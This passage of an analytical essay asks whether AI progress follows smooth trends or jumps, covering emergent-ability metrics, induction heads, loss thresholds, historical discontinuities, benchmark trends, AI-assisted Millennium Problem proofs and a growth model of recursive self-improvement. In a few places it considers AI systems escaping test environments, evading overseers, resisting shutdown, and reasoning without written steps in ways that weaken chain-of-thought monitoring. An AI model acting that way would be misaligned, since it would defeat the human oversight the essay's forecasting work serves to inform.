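For an answer with ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Correct steps out of ten, on average | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

As the chance of getting each step right rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the average number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, but the chance of a fully correct answer rises more than eightfold. The model in the top row gets a fully correct answer about once in a thousand attempts, so on a 100-question test it would most likely score zero and appear on a chart to have no ability.

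Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, which they asked to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, ability seemed to jump. When they scored the same answers by how many corrections each needed, performance improved steadily with model size. They then asked many more questions and found that even the smallest model sometimes gave a fully correct answer, and did so more often than chance would predict. They could use only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, a gap wide enough that even steady improvement could look sudden.

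They also examined the abilities that other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of those abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact marking, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the correct option most likely. This second rule can produce a jump even in a one-step task, because the probability of the correct option may rise for a long time before it overtakes the others. Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image models. A network that gradually got better at reconstructing pictures seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when they counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

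Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious and states that it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still counts emergent abilities among the most interesting phenomena in scaling, but notes that others dispute that they appear suddenly.

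### Which curve matters?

The right-hand column of the table matters to someone who needs a correct answer. A structural calculation with nine correct steps out of ten may still give a beam that breaks. A mathematical proof with one false step is not a proof, which may partly explain why AI's results in mathematics surged in 2026 after years of smaller gains. Nine correct steps are already very useful to a programmer who can easily fix the tenth, so usefulness in that case follows the smoother curve more closely. Both curves are real, and which one is the better guide depends on how easily someone can fix a partial success.

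A safety officer needs to know both a model's accuracy per step and its success rate on the whole task. If breaking into a network takes ten steps, a rise in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 per step raises the attack's chance of success from 11% to 60%. Someone who had measured accuracy per step could have predicted this. Attackers can also try more than once. At an 11% chance each time, ten independent attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success, so an officer who waits for a high score on the whole task will act too late.

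The formula also connects steady improvement to the time horizon. With a success rate of 0.90 per step, a model completes tasks of about seven steps half the time, and at 0.99 it completes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. So as the error rate falls steadily, the length of task a model can finish rises steadily, even though each particular task seems to become possible rather suddenly.

This assumes that every step improves gradually. If a model does nine steps with 99% accuracy each and cannot do the tenth at all, it never completes the task. Once it learns the tenth step equally well, it succeeds about 90% of the time. If it learns that step abruptly, the jump in success reflects a jump in ability, and average accuracy over the ten steps would have given little warning.

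### Abrupt learning inside a model

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The average error of these predictions, called the training loss, normally falls smoothly during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reports an abrupt change beneath that average.

An attention head is a model component that selects earlier tokens in the text to use. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace", even if that name never appeared in training. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form during a short window in training, when the model also becomes much better at using earlier text. No scheduled change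 in the training settings coincided with the window, and small models trained on different data went through the same change. They also got worse at predicting what came next when a repeated token was followed by something new, as expected if they had started to copy.

More recent work shows the same abruptness on particular tasks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a set of small open models with copies saved throughout training. It covered five model sizes, with ten training runs at each size that started from different random weights. Some of the smallest models never learned a simple repetition task. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

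Baherwani and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the correct token, which has no cutoff that could create a jump. The probability still jumped from one saved copy of the model to the next. Those copies were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of training. The researchers then imposed the attention patterns of a few heads from the copy after the jump on the copy before it. This recovered most of the gain, which is strong evidence that the model had learned something specific and that the scoring rule did not cause the jump.

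Training loss can fall smoothly even when a model learns skills abruptly in this way. If a model learns 10,000 small skills of equal weight, each suddenly but at a different time, each skill accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the total improvement. Baherwani and colleagues see their results as support for this explanation, but they studied elementary tasks and models with under a billion parameters.

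Grokking is a stranger kind of delay. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small, artificial datasets. The networks memorised their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Long afterwards, they began to get the new ones right, in some cases all of them. A developer who watched only the error on the training examples would have missed this improvement, because that error was already close to zero.

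However, grokking depends heavily on how researchers set up training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from the artificial tasks where it had first appeared. Grokking also fits large language models imperfectly, since their training usually stops well before they have memorised their whole dataset.

### A threshold in the loss

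Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their training loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 datasets.

On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On those, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Size affected scores only through its effect on the loss, which helps to explain why a small model with more or better training can overtake a larger one.

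The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced the usual marking with continuous measures. One was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. The score improved before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict, but this only brought the models closer to the score for guessing. A model that guesses by giving each of four options a 25% chance scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models did no better than this until their loss fell to 2.2.

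On the chart this is a bend, since scores climbed gradually after the threshold. It is also hard to use as a forecast. The value of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, and Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that larger models will have further thresholds. Even a known threshold would be difficult to convert into a model size. They use a standard formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters:

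loss = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is a floor that no model can get below, and N₀ and α are constants. If α were 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, reducing the second term by 10% would take a model about 2.9 times as large. A small mistake about the threshold would therefore become a large mistake about which model will cross it.

### Luck between training runs

Most charts of ability against size show a single model at each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add long numbers. The training used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As model size increased, the share of models that succeeded rose gradually.

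A steady rise in the odds of success can look like a jump. Suppose a training run has a 20% chance of succeeding for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. A laboratory that trains one of each has a 32% chance of seeing only the large model succeed, and a 32% chance of seeing only the medium and large ones succeed. Nearly two-thirds of laboratories would therefore report a clean jump, but they would disagree about where it was.

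The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, so the scoring did not create them. No model below a certain size succeeded. The first successes appeared suddenly at that size, which was well below the size at which most runs could do the task. The idea of a threshold was therefore partly right about when success became possible, and the idea of gradual change was partly right about how often runs succeeded as models grew.

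In a second experiment, the researchers randomized the weights in the final layers of 80 copies of a language model, then retrained the copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored nearly zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The others scored at least as well as guessing, as did all copies of a model three times as large retrained on the same mixture.

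The sudden improvement here was mostly in the ability to follow a format, so a jump in exam scores may not always reflect a jump in knowledge. This explanation may also apply to two of the four tests on which Du and colleagues found their threshold. It doesn't explain the mathematical word problems well, because they aren't multiple choice.

### Forecasting the change

If an abrupt change depends on some component forming first, researchers can watch for that component. Howe (2026) did this for induction in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a preprint by a single independent author. An induction head can work only after another head learns to attend to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small models on an artificial language, differing only in their random seed, and set an alarm to go off when this earlier head formed.

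In the median run, the alarm came 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training. An alarm based on the training loss was just as good at predicting the order in which the models would learn, but it typically came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a different language.

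Howe also tried to make the alarm fail. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the alarm went off in all ten models that could never acquire induction. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early change in behaviour. When the training settings changed, the gap between the alarm and the ability did not stay at 975 steps. The alarm's relative timing was more consistent, usually about 84% of the way to the step at which the ability appeared. An alarm at step 5,000 would therefore imply that the ability will arrive at around step 5,950.

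This result is encouraging, but Howe claims it only for small models and for abilities whose precursors researchers already understand. Copying from earlier text is a far simpler skill than hacking, and a laboratory that doesn't know which components hacking requires would not know what to monitor for early warning.

Another approach is to train a model further on the task of interest. According to *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that such fine-tuning can unlock abilities that smaller models have but cannot normally use. A laboratory could fine-tune its current model on a dangerous task to estimate what the next model might do without fine-tuning. It would also learn what someone who stole the current model could train it to do.

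### What this means for the two framings

Smooth scaling supports the product framing less than it may seem to. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, models went from guessing at mathematical word problems to starting to solve them as their loss fell from 2.3 to 2.1, a change that would have looked like a routine improvement. A company can predict its next model's average performance well and still not know whether the model will have a particular ability. That average is of little use to testers who need to know whether the model can break out of its test environment.

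However, these results do not show a jump in general capability, which would support the threshold framing. The abrupt changes were in copying, long addition and other narrow skills, while the average loss changed smoothly. The closest result to a general threshold is that scores on four quite different tests began to improve at the same loss. This suggests that several abilities can arrive together, which would matter if many jobs depended on them. But those four scores then rose gradually, and scores on the other eight tests had been rising since early in training.

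Threshold arguments are stronger when they concern one decisive ability, because missing a single step can stop a model from automating research or evading its overseers. Experiments show that small models can learn such a step abruptly, but they cannot show which step the most capable systems still lack, or whether they lack only one.

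## Have technologies, and AI itself, jumped ahead of their trends?

AI Impacts looked to history for evidence on whether a whole technology will leap ahead of its trend, because experiments on small models can't show this. Over about five years, its researchers searched for past jumps and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate, a measure that also works for AI.

### The search for historical jumps

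AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trends. The researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched for images of steep graphs. They left out many suggestions because they could not find data, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to deaths from syphilis.

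In these trends, AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them more than a hundred. Many of these were in patchy data, where almost any new point could look surprising. AI Impacts judged only 14 of the large jumps to be clear breaks from an established trend, and ten events caused all 14. Five of those events appear below, with multiples calculated from figures in Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary of the project.

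| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Multiple of the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | About 13, for a 98-word message |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 | About 4 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | About 2,250 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | About 35 |
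| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 | About 3 |

The nuclear figure can be checked roughly. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, which is two doublings. An early nuclear bomb was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, about 11 doublings beyond that. At the earlier rate of 500 years per doubling, this increase would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts, using fuller data, estimates about 7,000.

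Measured by cost per ton of TNT, the same bomb made no clear progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that, in 2014 dollars, an extra bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb. The comparison also leaves out the main military difference, that one aeroplane could now destroy a city. A gradualist and a believer in thresholds could each pick the measure that supports their view. They could do the same with AI, since a model might be the first machine able to do a task but do it no more cheaply than a person.

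AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* argues that the nuclear pile in Yudkowsky's argument explains little of the historical jump in explosive power. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually over that period, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump was so large because the bomb used a new source of energy, far denser than any chemical one, and AI Impacts sees no obvious equivalent in AI. The bomb is therefore weak evidence that AI will jump, though the pile is still a good illustration of how a threshold works.

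The transatlantic flight is a closer parallel. Planes improved steadily after 1903, but for 16 years none could cross the ocean nonstop, so their speed did not affect the transatlantic record. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record reflected years of progress in speed all at once. The first intercontinental missile followed a similar pattern. An unpowered projectile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first missile with enough range was bound to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. They would have needed to know the required speed in advance, though, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for an AI system that could automate research or resist shutdown.

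Large jumps did not always matter much. The 1858 telegraph cable worked for about a month, and a ship was faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words. The Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds. The printing press, which certainly mattered, produced no clear jump, but the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) finds that the first version of a technology almost always has very little practical value, and that improvement afterwards is very fast. If AI follows that pattern, society might have some time, but not much, between a jump in AI and its main effects.

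### What base rate can anyone draw from this?

Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 32% had at least one large, clear jump. That figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts calls the figure something like an upper bound, although it studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

The choice of unit makes even more difference. Large, clear jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, which gives a 1% chance over a decade. They also made up 1.4% of new data points. If a popular AI benchmark gets 20 new data points a year, the chance of at least one such jump in a year would be

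1 − 0.986^20 ≈ 25%.

The two estimates for a single year differ by a factor of about 250. One assumes that the chance of a jump depends on how much time passes, and the other that it depends on how often somebody tries something new. The historical data don't show which is right, because the data points were often years apart, while AI companies release models every few weeks. The study is good evidence that large jumps happen and are uncommon, but it doesn't support a precise probability of one in AI.

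The sample of 38 measures is more useful for showing where jumps occur. The 16 measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The three that came closest to measuring overall value had none. We should therefore expect individual AI benchmarks to jump more often than a broad index of ability.

Jumps also tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace warns that this quick observation needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a lull in which to catch up.

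Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose smoothly. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and that trend covered only two years.

### From the mainframe to the smartphone

Executives who use the product framing prefer a narrower comparison. As Makrehchi (2025) describes it in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, AI extends a fifty-year progression from personal computing to the internet to mobile devices.

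Computing and telecommunications have improved smoothly in cost and performance. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. It found none in telecommunications between 1840 and 2015, measured as the amount of data a link can carry multiplied by the distance. It also found none in the total capacity of cables under the Atlantic from 1956 to 2018, a period that includes the rise of the internet.

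How smooth the trend in computing performance looks depends partly on where it starts. The economist William Nordhaus measured performance back to calculation by hand and found a major break around the Second World War, when electronic machines arrived. The mainframe came after that break, so a history that starts with the mainframe contains only the smooth part. AI could be another product in the series or another break like the one that began it, and we can't tell which from the smoothness of the series.

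Smartphone use changed faster than the hardware did. The Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults had a smartphone in 2011 and 77% in 2016. A good smartphone needed a small, fast chip, a decent battery, a touchscreen and mobile data, all of which had been improving gradually. People bought one when all of these were good enough, much as planes took the transatlantic record once they had the range.

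Yet this fast adoption did not greatly disrupt the job market. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) measured changes in the structure of American employment since 1880 and found that 1990 to 2017, when the web and the smartphone spread, was less disruptive than any earlier period. This is probably the best historical evidence for the product framing, since it shows that a computing product can reach nearly everyone while the mix of jobs changes fairly slowly. However, Deming, Ong and Summers think AI could be on the scale of steam power or electricity, which disrupted work profoundly but over decades, and they see signs that change has sped up again.

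Makrehchi also treats the computing line as only one of three comparisons. He compares AI's risks to those of nuclear technology because the harm could be global and irreversible. He argues that no past transition was a true singularity, since new norms and institutions eventually made each one governable. In some of these cases that took a long time, and a society can learn to govern a technology only if it survives the early accidents.

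### AI measured against its own past

METR's time horizons are the best-known test of whether AI progress follows a trend. METR paid people to do a set of tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and used the average time of those who succeeded as each task's length. It then gave the same tasks to AI models. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that in the first results, which covered models released from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, starting from two seconds for GPT-2.

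Progress has since been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about sevenfold growth a year, for METR's stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80% of the time. These estimates differ widely, but all are well above the pre-2024 rate.

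GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is nearly eight doublings in 35 months. Under the old trend of one doubling every seven months, they would have taken about 54 months. Opus 4.6 therefore came about 19 months early, a gap that no single model accounts for.

METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and the people it timed had at most eight hours. In May 2026 it reported a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours might therefore get about the same result as one with a horizon of 200 hours, so METR's chart gives no evidence for or against a jump in the models released since.

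The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has more room at the top, because Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model and can add harder ones. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch's estimate from data up to the end of that year was that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Thirteen months later, the trend predicts

150 + 15 × (13/12) ≈ 166.

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, within a point of the trend's prediction, a difference equal to less than three weeks of progress. Epoch's later estimate of 14 points a year would make Astra about seven weeks early, which is still a small gap. Both rates come from data gathered before Astra, so its score was a fair test of whether progress would stay on trend, and it did.

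However, the trend Astra followed was itself new. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of around 8 points a year. At that rate, the top score would have risen from GPT-4's 125.8 to only about 154 by September 2026. Astra scored 13 points higher, which put it more than a year and a half ahead of the old trend, close to the result from METR's data.

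The trend has become steeper without a sudden jump. A ministry that made plans in early 2024 by extending the old trend would have underestimated progress by nearly a year at the new rate, and its error would grow by about 7 points every year. If it had waited for a jump before revising its plans, it would not yet have revised them. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace would be temporary and end in 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no sign of a slowdown by September 2026.

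The index is a limited test of the threshold framing. As with training loss, one ability could improve suddenly without moving the average much. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that extending a straight line often works but objects that the line doesn't show which height matters. Nobody can say whether an AI system able to escape correction would score 175 or 250.

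### Benchmarks that seem to leap

Progress on single benchmarks looks much less smooth. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at release was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, and Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness on 3 September.

Whether that last step was a jump depends on the scale. On a straight line, the score had risen by about 7.4 points a month and should have reached 40% by September, so Astra was about three months ahead. But a straight line is a strange expectation for a score that can't go above 100%, and forecasters often use odds instead, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rose 86-fold in about four months, from 0.005 to 0.43. At that rate, they would have grown four- to fivefold over the next six weeks. They grew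 a little under fourfold, to 1.68, so on this scale Astra was slightly behind. A benchmark less than six months old hardly has an earlier trend, and a scoring rule that needs many steps to go right can also make steady improvement look sudden.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% for Astra in September 2026. Between the two scores, Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The scores are therefore not exactly comparable, but the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise. Epoch then declared the set saturated, so it can no longer be used to measure how fast models improve.

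The best candidate for a real jump is a less famous measure, the length of task a model can do without writing out any reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, its authors had forecast about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the true figure is 30 minutes, Astra was more than three years ahead of a forecast that was only five months old. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solves nearly all the tasks in the set. The full range is 8 minutes to an hour, though even 8 minutes would be more than a year early.

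AI Impacts would not count a three-year jump, but this one may matter more than anything on the ECI, because OpenAI oversees its models mainly by reading the steps they write down. A general index could stay on trend while the ability that weakens this oversight ran years ahead.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Progress in mathematics is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI progress is continuous. According to Wang, models began to excel at a contest for strong school students in December 2024. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, also a contest for school students. By the end of November 2026, AI had produced or helped to produce claimed proofs of two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000.

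One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased system had proved they can. OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but found its 166 pages very hard to learn from. In late November, an AFP report in Gulf News, *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, still described the proof as apparently correct but not fully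 vetted.

The other was the Riemann Hypothesis, the conjecture that Wang cited. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who claimed the proof, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no person could read that much. A computer can check that each step follows from the last, but people still have to confirm that the code states the right problem.

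The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, did both within a day. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes their checks:

- Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched the library's statement exactly.
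- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

They declared "full confidence" that it was correct. Alpöge had also claimed a generalised version, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that this covers only one family of related functions, not every version of the conjecture. On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance, so it could not award a prize for either problem before late 2028. The Riemann proof had been formally verified, but few people, if any, understood it.

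Mathematicians had solved one Millennium Problem in 26 years, and then two more proofs arrived in 73 days. At the old rate, those two would have taken 52 years, so by a simple count this was an enormous jump. But one earlier solution is weak evidence of a trend, and AI Impacts' method requires at least two earlier points. The count also excludes almost finished proofs, so it would stay flat while ability rose, like the transatlantic speed record before 1919.

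The two cases also differ in how far ahead of people AI was. Mathematicians were already close on Navier–Stokes, and Martin Hairer, a leading expert, told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next Millennium Problem solved. OpenAI may have brought the solution forward by only a few years. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the Riemann Hypothesis, told AFP that he had not expected the proof and doubted that any human was about to find it. AI might have been decades ahead of human mathematicians on that problem, though nobody can know.

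Part of the change came from increased effort. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a related, easier problem before OpenAI put roughly 10,000 on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. The effort rose from about 5,000 agent-hours to about 880,000, which would equal around 440 working years if an agent-hour were worth as much as a mathematician's hour, which it may well not be. A model that is on trend can produce a startling result when its owner runs 10,000 copies of it. Grace also lists a sudden rise in spending among the possible causes of the nuclear jump.

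The Riemann proof depended more on one person. Alpöge said he steered the work towards a promising approach, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the proof.

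People inside the companies saw a steadier path than people outside. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Navier–Stokes result the culmination of progress over the previous twelve months. Anthropic had announced in August that an unreleased Claude had improved an old result related to the Riemann Hypothesis, so Conrey's surprise in November came after at least one public sign of progress. The order of the two proofs is mild evidence for continuity, because AI first solved the problem that experts thought was closest to a solution, and solved the one that looked harder ten weeks later. Mathematicians could test this by ranking other open problems by how many years they expect each to take, then recording which ones AI solves, in what order, and with how many agents.

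## Can AI that does AI research make progress run away?

AI progress has already sped up once, and the most common reason to expect it to speed up again is that AI now helps with AI research. The argument goes back to Good's 1965 paper. Because an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be better than people at designing machines, he concluded there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

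Most of Good's argument follows from his definition, but "unquestionably" does not. A better machine is a better designer, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. If the difficulty rises faster than the designer's ability, each round takes longer than the last, and progress slows even though machines do all the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and set out the measurements needed to settle it.

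### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard model of how research produces growth, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it has two quantities. *A* is the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given ability, so doubling *A* halves the computing power required. *R* is the research effort. Leaving out a constant that sets the units,

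growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. λ may well be lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. Phil Trammell writes in the title of his July 2026 report for Epoch AI (cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026) that "parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity" even after AI automates research. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that a fixed research effort can achieve.

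While people do all the research, *R* grows only when companies hire more of them or buy more chips. Now suppose AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

Whether progress runs away depends on the ratio r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. As software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

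Take β = 1 and let the first doubling take 4 months. With λ = 1.2, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. The doublings take 4 months, then 3.5, then 3.0, and so on. The sum of this endless series is finite:

4 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 31 months.

With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before, and the sum has no limit.

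| Improvement in software | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 23 months | 40 months | 81 months |
| 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 29 months | 80 months | 34 years |
| 30 doublings (about a billionfold) | 30 months | 10 years | 141 years |
| Infinitely many | 31 months | Never | Never |

A small change in r can therefore completely change the outcome. At r = 0.95 progress gradually slows, and at r = 1.05 the formula reaches infinity in just under ten years. r could drift from one value to the other without anything unusual happening in the research. This is a precise version of the threshold framing that doesn't require a jump in capability.

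A runaway would also be hard to notice at first. After a year, software would be about 12 times as efficient with λ = 1.2 and about 6 times as efficient with λ = 0.8. The first three doublings would take 4, 3.5 and 3.0 months with λ = 1.2, and 4, 4.6 and 5.3 months with λ = 0.8. The noise in benchmarks is much larger than these differences.

No real system can double infinitely many times. A chip can do only so many operations a second, and even a perfect program needs some of them. Cunningham and colleagues note that code using a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency can improve only by a factor of two. Training time also sets a limit. With λ = 1.2, the thirtieth doubling would have to take about two days, which leaves hardly any time to train a large model. The curve would flatten long before month 31, but software could already be thousands of times more efficient when it did.

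A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy, argues that growth in machine intelligence cannot literally become infinite and that exponential growth need not feel like an explosion. Its example is the author's savings account, which grows exponentially at 1% a year without suddenly making the author rich. That is true, but money at 1% takes about 70 years to double, whereas the software in the middle column of the table improves eightfold every year.

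### If people still do part of the work

AI does not yet do all AI research, so the model needs one more number. Let *s* be the percentage by which research effort rises when software gets 1% better. It is 0 if AI contributes nothing and 1 in the fully automated case above. The loop sustains itself only if

r × s > 1.

We can call r × s the strength of the loop. A loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress. At 0.5, each improvement leads to further improvements half as large, those lead to others a quarter as large as the first, and the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Progress settles at twice the pace without the loop, as long as companies keep adding people and chips at the usual rate. In general the multiple is 1/(1 − strength), so a strength of 0.8 gives five times the pace and 0.9 gives ten.

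This makes "Has recursive self-improvement begun?" a poor question. A laboratory could truthfully answer yes whether the loop's strength was 0.2, 0.6 or 1.1, but only at 1.1 would progress keep accelerating without more people or chips. Full automation isn't necessary for runaway progress, since if *r* were 2, an *s* just above 0.5 could be enough, with people still contributing a good deal. Nor is it sufficient, because progress would slow down even under full automation if *r* were 0.8.

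### How strong is the loop?

If software and research effort both grow steadily, r is simply the growth rate of one divided by the growth rate of the other. Cunningham and colleagues take an estimate that software efficiency triples each year and assume that research effort triples too, which makes r equal to 1, exactly on the dividing line. They call the calibration very rough, and other estimates of software progress that they cite would move r to either side of the line:

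| Software efficiency, growth per year | What it covers | r, if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | First stage of training, at the largest scale | 0.8 |
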